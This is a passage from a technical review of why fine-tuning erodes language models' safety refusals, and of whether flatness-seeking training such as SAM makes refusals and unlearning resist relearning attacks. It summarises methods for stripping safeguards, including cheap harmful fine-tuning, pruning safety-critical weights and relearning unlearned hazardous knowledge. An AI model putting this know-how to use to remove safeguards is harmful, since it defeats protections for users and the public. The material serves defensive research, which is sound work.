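| Dolly, one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The run on ten harmful examples took only five gradient steps on Llama-2 and cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer could do the same kind of damage by accident when fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca or Dolly. Mixing in examples of refusals helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave the worst kind of answer to 23.0% of the requests when 100 refusals were added to the 100 harmful examples.

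Researchers have since offered three main explanations. Some fine-tuning data may weaken refusals from the first training step. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss may bend the training path towards changing the weights that refusals depend on. Or the model may still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning but no longer act on that recognition. All three assume that refusals depend on a small part of the model.

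### Weights that matter mainly for refusals

The best-known evidence for that assumption comes from deleting weights. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, studied the Llama-2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights. One of their methods gives each weight w the score

|w × ∂L/∂w|,

where L is the loss on a set of refusals. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They scored the weights again on general instructions, then took the weights that ranked high for refusals and dropped any that also ranked high for general instructions.

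This left about 3% of the weights. Setting them to zero raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell only slightly. General ability fell so little partly because the selection excluded the weights most important for general instructions.

Springer and colleagues report that removing a random 3% of a model's weights has almost no effect on its refusals. If those weights are of typical size, deleting them moves the weight vector by about 17% of its length (the square root of 0.03). So refusals survive a large random deletion, much as they survive large Gaussian noise.

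Wei and colleagues tried to protect refusals by freezing the important weights, but this helped only against minor changes to the model. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Deleting some weights can show that refusals depend on them, but fine-tuning can still adjust the remaining 97% to produce a compliant answer.

### The dispute over safety subspaces

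A related defence would identify the directions in weight space that encode safety and remove any movement along them from a fine-tuning update. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such directions exist in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers.

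The share of the update inside the subspace was about the same for harmful updates as for mathematical ones, whereas a subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful updates. Keeping only that share of a mathematics update improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large random share did, and the same treatment of a harmful update made the model more harmful. Movement along these directions strongly affects behaviour, whether good or bad.

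In another test, a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. Removing the candidate directions from the update lowered both harmfulness and mathematical accuracy, so the defence made the model safer only by also undoing useful learning.

This result can be consistent with the deletion experiment because the two studies selected different things. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for the directions in which safety training had moved the weights furthest. How far the weights moved in a direction doesn't measure its curvature, so refusals may be very sensitive to a direction in which training hardly moved them. Wei and colleagues selected weights by their estimated effect on refusals. A small set of weights can matter mainly for refusals even if fine-tuning updates can't be split into a safe part and a harmful part.

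Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the activations that harmful and mathematical prompts produced. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently share more of their main directions with each other than with those from the mathematical prompts. A model might still be able to tell harmful prompts from mathematical ones, because activations can differ along a direction they share. Points at +1 and −1 on a line span the same one-dimensional space, but a threshold at zero separates them. The results count against defences that filter updates through the main directions of safety training. They are weaker evidence about whether refusals depend on a few sharp directions.

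### Data that conflict with refusals from the first step

The simplest explanation of the damage needs only the slopes of two losses. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss and s the gradient of the loss on refusals. A small training step with learning rate η changes the refusal loss by about

−η g·s,

so the loss rises when the two gradients point in opposing directions. Even a harmless-looking example can have such a gradient. In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), researchers searched ordinary instruction data for examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples and differed from those of safe ones. Fine-tuning on the best 100 matches did far more damage than fine-tuning on 100 random examples, and about as much as using 100 harmful ones.

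The length of the gradient matters too. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,000 Dolly examples, the attack success rate depended on how they chose the examples.

| Examples chosen | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with large gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the dataset's answer was a few words long and the model would have written much more. A mismatch in format may therefore be enough to weaken refusals.

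Bach and colleagues suspected that these examples push a model back towards its state before safety training. They compared the gradients with that direction, using only the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most in each part of the model. In the final layer, larger gradients pointed that way slightly more often, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. The middle layers showed no such effect, so support for the idea is weak. Large gradients could also do harm just by moving the model further. But capping their length didn't solve the problem, so the content of the examples also seems to matter.

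Conflict with safety makes the damage worse, but refusals can break without much of it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Guo and colleagues who flipped single bits, tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They used Llama-3.1-8B as released and two versions with extra safety training, on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They fine-tuned each version on 100 random Alpaca examples, and on the 100 that conflicted least with safety according to each of two published methods. The first method comes from *What is in Your Safe Data?*. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning.

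| Version of the model | Random 100 | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Avoiding conflict helped in five of the six comparisons, but in all six, more than half of the harmful requests still succeeded. The least conflicting examples in Alpaca may still conflict with refusals a little, so the experiment can't rule out conflict as a cause, but it does show that screening data this way gives poor protection.

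### A training path that bends

The curvature theory of Springer and colleagues covers updates that begin with no conflict. Let F be the Fisher matrix for refusals at the original weights, and let P project a weight change onto F's d sharpest directions. Let g and K be the gradient and Hessian of the new loss, where K determines how g changes during training. The theory's three conditions are as follows.

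1. Few sensitive directions: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. A start almost at right angles to them: the length of Pg is at most ε.
3. A path that bends towards them: the length of √F·P·K·g is at least γ.

After a short training time t, the weights have moved by about

−tg + ½t²Kg.

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions because of the second condition. The other term does have one, and it grows with t². Multiplying by √F gives more weight to directions with more curvature, and the resulting length is at least

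½γt² − εt,

apart from terms in t³ and higher powers. The refusal loss is roughly half the square of this length. If ε is negligible, the loss therefore grows as γ²t⁴/8, and doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. When the first gradient already has a sizeable component along the sensitive directions, the loss grows with t² and doubling the time multiplies it by only four.

However, the three conditions don't guarantee this law. They describe the refusal loss only at the starting point, and its valley may bend too. In the earlier example with two weights, the old loss was 50a², the new loss was −b − ab, and the old loss reached about 0.8 at t = 0.5. Now suppose that the old loss is

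50(a − ½b²)².

It has the same Fisher matrix at the starting point as before, so all three conditions hold with the same numbers. But the floor of its valley now curves almost the same way as the training path. At t = 0.5 the loss is only about 0.003, and it grows with the eighth power of time. In this example, a change in the sensitive directions during training removes the fourth-power term entirely, whereas Springer and colleagues state that such changes alter their result only by constant factors and smaller terms. The law therefore also requires that the region where refusals stay intact doesn't bend along with the path.

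The experiments test only part of the theory. Using 100 safe answers to harmful prompts, Springer and colleagues confirmed that a few Fisher eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. They didn't measure the bending itself, but calculated an overlap score for each finished fine-tuning run,

ΔWᵀFΔW,

where ΔW is the change in the weights, compressed by a random projection. A high score means that the update has moved the model along directions to which refusals are sensitive.

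They compared this score with the harmfulness of two small models after training on seven datasets. Two of the datasets contain bad medical or financial advice and come from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehaviour. The table shows some of the harmfulness results for LLaMA-3.2-3B, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning.

| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
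|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 100 random examples | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Alpaca, 100 chosen for gradients like those of harmful data | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score distinguished the harmful examples and the bad advice from the harmless datasets, but it didn't clearly distinguish the chosen Alpaca examples, which did almost as much damage as the bad advice. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, which makes a Fisher matrix measured before fine-tuning less relevant.

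Even where the score works, it doesn't show that the training path bent toward the sensitive directions. It depends only on where the weights ended up, so an update that moved along those directions from the first step would score just as high. Its success is evidence that such directions exist, but not for the proposed way of reaching them. Computing the score also requires the finished weight changes, so it can flag a model before safety tests but not before training.

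Fine-tuning didn't damage every model's safety training. LoRA training on school mathematics left LLaMA's score unchanged, although Springer and colleagues describe degradation as unavoidable. The same data raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to 3.63, so the training data alone can't explain which models lose their refusals.

### When compliance outweighs refusal

Guo and colleagues locate the problem near the model's output. In their account, a model learns to recognise harmful content during pretraining, and safety training connects this recognition to a refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data disturbs the connection but leaves the recognition in place, which they call a failure of routing.

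For their first piece of evidence, they took the activations after each layer and applied the calculation that normally turns the last layer's activations into scores for the next word. They compared the highest score among words that open a refusal with the highest among words that open a compliant answer. In the version with 10,000 safety examples, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

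Next, they copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin in favour of refusal. The design nearly guarantees a high figure here, because only a normalisation step and one matrix come between the final layer's activations and the model's scores for the next word.

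The results for earlier layers are more informative. Copying their activations restored less of the margin, which suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers can override a healthy intermediate state. But the experiment changed activations at only one position, so the later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's processing of the rest of the prompt. This may also have weakened the effect of copying an early layer.

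The third piece of evidence is that refusals return easily. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Guo and colleagues also lowered the attack success rate without further training, by making the damaged models start their answers with an apology such as "I'm sorry". The rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

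This is an easy repair for a developer who has weakened refusals by accident, but it is weaker as evidence of what the model retained. Ten examples can also remove refusals, so quick recovery may show only that this behaviour is easy to switch in either direction. An apology makes a refusal the natural continuation, whether or not the model has recognised the request as harmful. Repeating both tests on a model that never had safety training would help to show whether the results depend on that training. Guo and colleagues also checked the repaired models with exams that wouldn't reveal whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests.

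Researchers disagree about how much safety training survives fine-tuning. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares plots of the loss around Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning on a task. The shape of the loss changed by 1.46% on harmful content, compared with 20.37% on general instructions. The paper concludes that safety behaviours shift to less influential parts of the weight space rather than disappearing. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples moved its internal refusal directions and made them respond less strongly to harmful requests. The training data may explain the difference, because harmful examples teach the model to give answers it used to refuse, while ordinary data may leave its handling of harmful content mostly unchanged.

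### Was the fine-tuning mild?

The routing account would be most convincing if fine-tuning had removed refusals and left everything else almost unchanged. The next table shows how fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples affected the attack success rate and the score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, in Guo and colleagues' main experiment.

| Model | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2% → 75.4% | 68.6% → 55.0% |
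| with 256 safety examples | 0% → 85.7% | 66.5% → 52.5% |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0% → 59.6% | 63.1% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3% → 63.6% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| with 256 safety examples | 0% → 72.4% | 74.0% → 70.9% |
| with 10,000 safety examples | 0% → 67.5% | 73.7% → 68.7% |

The Llama models lost between 14 and 16 points on the exam. Guessing gives 25%, so they lost roughly a third or more of their original score above chance. Fine-tuning had damaged these models broadly, and the loss of refusals may have been part of that damage. The Qwen results are better evidence for a selective failure, because those models lost only three to five points but complied with about as many harmful requests as the Llama models did.

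Guo and colleagues used harsh training settings, changing all the weights at a learning rate of 0.00005. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, had already identified that rate as a cause of safety problems. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Dolly at that rate, the attack success rate rose early and stayed high however long the training lasted. They argue that poor settings cause much of the damage that others attribute to fine-tuning itself.

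After training on Dolly with ordinary settings, 16.0% of harmful requests succeeded. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and related settings reduced this to 4.6% and slightly improved instruction-following. On Alpaca, similar tuning reduced the rate from 18.5% to 8.1% but slightly worsened instruction-following. Training on a third instruction dataset, ORCA, did almost no harm to refusals even without this tuning. Qi and colleagues had also found that higher learning rates and smaller batches increased the damage.

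The distance that fine-tuning moves the weights can't fully explain the damage, since Chen and colleagues' run on harmful examples moved them less than any of their other runs and still destroyed refusals. Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to moving too far from the original weights, and the attack success rate in their runs rose with that distance. But a penalty on the distance only reduced the rate from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly and left it unchanged on Alpaca. A stronger penalty might have worked better.

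Their most effective method averages the weights over the course of training:

θ̄ₜ = ηθ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − η)θₜ,

where θₜ stands for the weights after step t and θ̄ₜ for their running average. With η = 0.25, this reduced the attack success rate to 2.7% on Dolly. Kim and colleagues say that the average keeps the model close to its original weights. As written, however, the formula gives the newest weights three quarters of the total, so the average trails them by only about a third of a step. That is hard to square with such a large improvement, and the reason for it remains unclear.

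Gentler training reduces successful jailbreaks but doesn't prevent them. On one set of jailbreak prompts, 37.3% of attacks succeeded against the averaged model, compared with 57.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who publishes a model's weights also can't make other people use gentle settings, so these methods only help when the person fine-tuning the model wants to keep its refusals.

Kim and colleagues also found that refusals survive only a limited amount of random noise. When they added Gaussian noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004 per weight, while general ability declined only slowly. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had found safety and general knowledge about equally tolerant of noise in their Llama and Qwen models. Refusals may therefore be among the first behaviours that noise destroys in some models.

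### Why low curvature didn't protect refusals

Guo and colleagues measured curvature before and after both safety training and fine-tuning. For each part of the network, they calculated the largest Fisher eigenvalue for refusals, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction. Safety training lowered this eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so by this measure the refusals lay in a much flatter region.

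Fine-tuning still undid the safety training in these models. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the version with 10,000 safety examples complied with harmful requests somewhat less often than the released model, but that is very little protection for such a large drop in curvature. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same extra safety training gave no protection.

Fine-tuning raised the largest curvature eigenvalue for refusals 11.2-fold in the last layer's output projection, while the eigenvalue continued to fall in the middle layers. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the curvature for those questions rose only 1.2-fold there. Low curvature measured before the update therefore didn't predict that refusals would survive it, because the update moved the model to weights where the curvature was higher.

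A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model either refuses or complies, and refuses with probability p. Guo and colleagues estimate curvature from the squared gradient of log p. The squared gradient with respect to the log-odds of refusing is (1 − p)².

| Probability of refusing | Log-odds | Measured curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0001 |

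Raising the probability of refusal from 90% to 99% lowers the measured curvature a hundredfold. But an update that steadily reduces the log-odds has to go only about twice as far to make compliance as likely as refusal. On the way, the curvature returns to 0.01 and then rises further. The curvature can therefore be very low at the start even when the model is quite close to that point.

High confidence probably explains some of the measured flattening. Guo and colleagues took their 100 test examples from the data they had used for the extra safety training, so the model had already learned to give those refusals confidently. The later sharpening could likewise result from the refusals failing, since the gradient grows as a refusal becomes less likely. Confidence alone doesn't easily explain why the curvature rose in the last layers and fell in the middle ones. That pattern fits their view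 that the output side matters most. LoRA and a training method designed to find flat regions both reduced the damage from fine-tuning on 100 examples, but each also changes the update in other ways, so these results don't show that the sharpening caused the refusals to fail.

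## Does training for flatness make a behaviour harder to change?

The low curvature that Guo and colleagues measured around refusals was a by-product of extra safety training and may have mostly reflected the model's confidence. Other researchers train for flatness on purpose and then measure how much of a behaviour survives further training.

### Two ways to train for flatness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the present weights. Finding that highest point exactly would take too long, so each training step uses an estimate:

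1. Compute the gradient g at the present weights θ.
2. Move a distance ρ up the gradient, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to θ and take an ordinary training step with the second gradient.

In the earlier two-weight network, the gradient at (1.2, 1) is (0.2, 0.24). With ρ = 0.1, the trial move leads to about (1.26, 1.08), where the gradient is (0.39, 0.46). SAM uses this larger gradient to update the weights from (1.2, 1).

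For small ρ, this amounts to minimising L(θ) + ρ‖g‖, as Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. The added term favours flat regions. For the same error in the output, the gradient near (10, 0.1) is about seven times as long as near (1, 1), so SAM pushes the network towards the balanced setting.

Training with Gaussian noise is simpler than SAM and takes one gradient per step instead of two. Each step adds fresh noise to every weight, computes the gradient at the noisy weights and applies it to the original weights. This minimises the average loss over the noise, which near a minimum is about L(θ) + ½σ² tr(H), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues.

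In principle, SAM targets worst-case sharpness and noise training targets average-case sharpness, but what SAM reduces also depends on the batch size. Wen and colleagues proved that SAM reduces worst-case sharpness when every step uses the whole dataset, but average-case sharpness when every step uses a single example. If each example has one output and the network fits it perfectly, the squared loss on that example curves in only one direction, so the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Averaging over examples gives the sum of the eigenvalues for the whole loss, which measures average-case sharpness. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) notes that small batches are essential to SAM's benefits on new data, so the version people use in practice lies somewhere between these two cases.

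### How flatness limits forgetting

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, explain why flatness should help. Suppose a network learns one task and then a second, which moves its weights by Δw. If the first task's loss was at a minimum and is nearly quadratic over that distance, it rises by about

½ΔwᵀHΔw ≤ ½λmax‖Δw‖²,

where H is the Hessian of the first task's loss and λmax is its largest eigenvalue.

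The bound also implies that the weights must move at least √(2F/λmax) for the old loss to rise by F. With a top curvature of 100, a rise of 0.5 takes a move of at least 0.1 units. Reducing the curvature to 25 doubles this minimum to 0.2, so someone who trains in a straight line at a steady pace needs only twice as many steps to overcome a fourfold reduction in curvature. If the retraining is meant to reverse the old behaviour, it succeeds only when the old loss is high, so flatness increases the distance the weights must move but does not prevent the reversal.

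Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that how far the weights move depends mainly on the second round of training. They tested this on two tasks that used handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. They trained each task with either an ordinary method or one that encourages wide minima.

| First task | Second task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Wide | 1.6 |
| Wide | Ordinary | 4.8 |
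| Ordinary | Wide | 12.5 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 19.4 |

Widening the first minimum reduced forgetting about fourfold even when the second round of training was ordinary, and widening both minima reduced it twelvefold. A developer who publishes a model's weights can count only on the smaller reduction, because someone else chooses how to run the second round.

They also argue that the bound is usually loose, because in a high-dimensional space the weight changes from training on the second task can be treated as random relative to the sharp directions. Forgetting would then depend more on the sum of the eigenvalues than on the largest one. The assumption of randomness is reasonable for an unrelated task, but much less so for retraining that targets the old behaviour.

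### Flat pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained language models with either SAM or AdamW, the standard optimiser. They fine-tuned the models until both did equally well on new data, then compared how much worse each had become on the original kind of text. For models with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on program code raised the loss on the original kind of text by 0.5 after AdamW pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM.

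A larger test used OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and applied SAM only for the last 50 billion. Before fine-tuning, this model scored slightly lower than the AdamW version on a set of standard tests (42.9 against 43.2). After fine-tuning, it had forgotten 31% and 22% less than the AdamW version on two mathematics datasets and 35% less on an instruction dataset. The paper's conclusion reports no such gain on a music dataset.

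Watts and colleagues also measured the curvature along the line that each fine-tuning run followed, and found that SAM lowered it. This measurement is better evidence than a test with random noise because it concerns the change that caused the forgetting, but it is only available after fine-tuning. The quadratic formula usually predicted more forgetting than they observed, and became less accurate at high fine-tuning learning rates.

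The SAM models also tolerated Gaussian noise better. Watts and colleagues trained with small batches, so they had expected SAM to lower the average curvature.

Chen and colleagues compared SAM with Gaussian-noise training directly. They pretrained their model with 127 million weights from scratch in several ways, and measured its loss on the original kind of text after random noise and after fine-tuning. The table shows some of the results, where the fine-tuning was on web text. "Dropout" here means adding noise to the network's activations during training.

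| Pretraining method | No change | Noise of 0.015 per weight | Noise of 0.035 | Fine-tuned, 1.1 units | Fine-tuned, 3.9 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.29 | 7.41 | 4.90 | 8.53 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.23 | 6.62 | 5.29 | 8.64 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 3.19 | 5.01 | 3.26 | 8.26 |
| Dropout, strength 0.1 | 3.06 | 3.15 | 4.97 | 6.73 | 10.42 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.15 | 3.52 | 3.37 | 6.69 |

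Noise training gave the best protection when fine-tuning moved the weights a long way. On web text, mathematics and code, it had a lower loss than SAM with the larger radius once the weights had moved about 2.8 units, but SAM did better on all three for movements up to about 1.7 units.

Chen and colleagues found that models that tolerate Gaussian noise better don't always forget less, although they conclude that noise tolerance reliably predicts forgetting. The dropout model tolerated noise better than the AdamW model but forgot far more when fine-tuned on web text. SAM with the smaller radius shows the same mismatch. Noise tolerance and resistance to fine-tuning are related, since both improved in the noise-trained model, but a developer couldn't rely on a ranking of these models by one to rank them by the other.

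In a longer experiment, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss on the original data from 2.94 to 3.49 after AdamW training and from 2.97 to 3.37 after noise training. The smaller increase is useful to a developer who wants to add skills without losing old ones. Both models learned the new data at nearly the same rate, so the flatter region did not noticeably slow new learning.

### Flatness against relearning

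Fan and colleagues tested SAM against fine-tuning meant to undo earlier training, which those experiments did not do. They trained Zephyr-7B, a chat model with about seven billion weights, to unlearn hazardous biological knowledge. Their basic method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the text to be forgotten as bad answers, while a second loss preserves general ability. In the relearning step, they then fine-tuned the model on a few of the forgotten examples.

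If ℓf is the forgetting loss and ℓr the loss on data the model should keep, they minimise

max ℓf(θ + δ) + λℓr(θ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ,

where λ sets the balance between the two. SAM therefore makes only the forgetting flat, and it does so during unlearning, before any attack. For comparison, they replaced the worst-case change δ with Gaussian noise, which they call randomised smoothing. They also tried penalties on the gradient's length and on curvature, and averaging the weights over the course of training.

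The table shows unlearning effectiveness, which is 1 minus the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing would give an effectiveness of 0.75.

| Method | Before relearning | 20 examples, 1 pass | 20 examples, 2 passes | 20 examples, 3 passes | 40 examples, 1 pass | 60 examples, 1 pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
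| with SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| with randomised smoothing | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| with curvature penalty | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| with gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| with weight averaging | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

After three passes through 20 examples, the unlearning score for NPO alone had fallen to 0.37, close to its value before unlearning. Randomised smoothing kept the score at 0.42 and SAM kept it at 0.59. If 0.37 counts as full recovery of the knowledge, SAM preserved about 59% of the unlearning and smoothing about 14%. SAM reduced general ability only slightly, lowering the score on the MMLU exam from 0.44 to 0.42.

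SAM did much worse against more varied data. Its score fell to 0.45 when the attack used one pass through 60 examples instead of three passes through 20, even though the total number of examples shown was the same. By the same calculation, only 22% of the unlearning survived. An attacker with 60 examples of the forgotten text instead of 20 can therefore overcome most of the protection.

The protection also depends on the radius, ρ, within which SAM keeps the loss low. Fan and colleagues used ρ = 0.01. A radius of 0.001 helped little, and one of 0.1 interfered with the unlearning itself. In a different model of similar size, Chen and colleagues' short training run on harmful examples moved the weights 0.071 units, so relearning may well go beyond the 0.01 radius, where SAM doesn't guarantee protection.

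Fan and colleagues also plotted the loss around each unlearned model along random directions. The loss looked smooth for all five added methods, although the methods differed widely in how well they resisted relearning. A reader couldn't have told from these plots that SAM was the best of the five.

SAM also helped against less direct attacks. After fine-tuning on 60 examples of news, mathematics or film reviews, the model unlearned with SAM still retained less of the hazardous knowledge than the one unlearned with NPO alone. It also withstood adversarial prompts that recovered much of this knowledge from the NPO-only model, but so did the model trained with randomised smoothing.

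### Does each kind of flatness suit its own kind of change?

SAM protected better than Gaussian noise against relearning, but Gaussian noise protected better against longer runs of ordinary fine-tuning. This may mean that training against worst-case weight changes, as SAM does, protects best against directed changes, while training against average-case changes protects best against incidental ones. The geometry of weight space supports this, since Gaussian noise rarely moves the weights in the kind of direction an attacker would.

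But the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish the rule. Fan and colleagues applied SAM during a short unlearning run on a finished model with seven billion weights, and measured a specific body of knowledge. Chen and colleagues applied it throughout the pretraining of a model about 55 times smaller, and measured loss on general text.

Neither study matched the strength of the two methods, either. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the noise adds about ½ × 0.01² × tr(H) to the loss, while SAM in its full worst-case form with ρ = 1 would add about ½λmax. These penalties are equal only if tr(H), the sum of the eigenvalues, is 10,000 times λmax, the largest eigenvalue. If the sum is greater than that, noise training is the stronger treatment and might outperform SAM for that reason alone.

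How far the weights move may explain the results equally well. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SAM with the larger radius did best after short movements, and relearning from a few dozen examples is a short training run. SAM could then be the better choice for small changes and noise training for large ones, whatever the intent behind the change. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train versions of one model with each method at several strengths, then test each version against random noise, unrelated fine-tuning and relearning.

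Different kinds of fine-tuning call for different protection. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares NPO with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text. The scores measure how much of the forgotten ability came back, so lower is better. After fine-tuning on three unrelated datasets, RMU scored between 0.32 and 0.36 and NPO between 0.53 and 0.70. After relearning, NPO did slightly better, at 0.69 against 0.79. A safeguard that passes a test with unrelated data may therefore fail against relearning. But the same study found that methods designed for robustness usually also helped against attacks they weren't designed for, which suggests that protection doesn't have to match the threat exactly.

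### Later tests of SAM in unlearning

The idea has also worked well in one new setting, models that describe pictures. Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, used SAM to train these models not to mention objects that weren't there. LLaVA made this mistake in 49.4% of its captions. A standard unlearning method lowered the rate to 41.8%, but relearning on 140 examples raised it to 48.9%. With SAM, the rate was 34.4% before relearning and 34.6% after.

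The protection was weaker in another model, mPLUG-Owl. Relearning raised its error rate from 43.6% to 59.1% with the standard method and from 37.3% to 45.8% with SAM. SAM roughly halved the increase, which is still useful to a developer who wants a correction to survive routine updates.

Results on language models are less encouraging. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, tested 14 unlearning methods on facts about fictional authors, then fine-tuned each model on 20 of the forgotten examples. They found that the models recovered much of the material whichever method was used, and that no defence built on NPO, including Fan and colleagues' approach, removed this weakness.

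Yin and colleagues attribute the failures to the forgetting loss. They measured how strongly each model favoured the correct next word over its closest rival, at the point in the answer where the model was least certain. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, unlearning stopped while the model still favoured the correct word more than a model that had never seen the data did. With NPO, the training signal to forget weakens as the correct word becomes improbable, and SAM doesn't restore it. They added a loss that maintains this signal, which on average reduced the overlap between the attacked model's answers and the forgotten text from 0.41 to 0.18, but also somewhat reduced general ability.

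Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also found that unlearning with SAM remained open to reversal in Llama-3.1-8B. Their attack was much heavier, since it fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the remaining 20%. They offer a different explanation, based on the model's activations. Unlearning mostly changes the few directions in which activations vary most, and relearning reverses these changes first. In their simplified theory, the share recovered after T steps in a direction with variance σ² is about

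1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a constant. By the time a high-variance direction has recovered 95% of the change, one with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 3%. The measurements agree with the general pattern, as relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in the dominant directions. On this account, where in the model the unlearning happens matters more than how flat the loss is around it.

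Two other papers differ on how well unlearning with NPO combined with SAM withstands relearning. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that relearning on 60 examples lowered the forgetting score only from 0.56 to 0.54. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a "catastrophic collapse" after relearning.

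*Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) reports that randomised smoothing resisted relearning best among the gradient-based optimisers it compared. A gradient-free optimiser, which estimates slopes by comparing losses at slightly different weights, resisted relearning even better but preserved the least general ability. The paper suggests this method reaches a separate basin. If so, the route from the old behaviour to the new one could matter as much as the local curvature.

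Flatness may be the wrong aim for some kinds of forgetting. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, found that SAM generally improved unlearning in image classifiers. However, their best method used SAM only on the data to be kept and deliberately increased sharpness on the data to be forgotten. They were trying to erase the traces of particular images, including traces that would reveal whether an image had been in the training set. This goal differs from making relearning slow, so their result doesn't contradict Fan and colleagues'.

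### Seeking flatness during later fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues left the safety training unchanged and instead applied a flatness method, adaptive SAM, during the later fine-tuning on Alpaca, the harmless instruction dataset. Adaptive SAM scales its trial step to the size of each weight. They also tried LoRA, which limits the form of the update without seeking flatness. The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning on 100 and then on 5,000 examples.

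| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adaptive SAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
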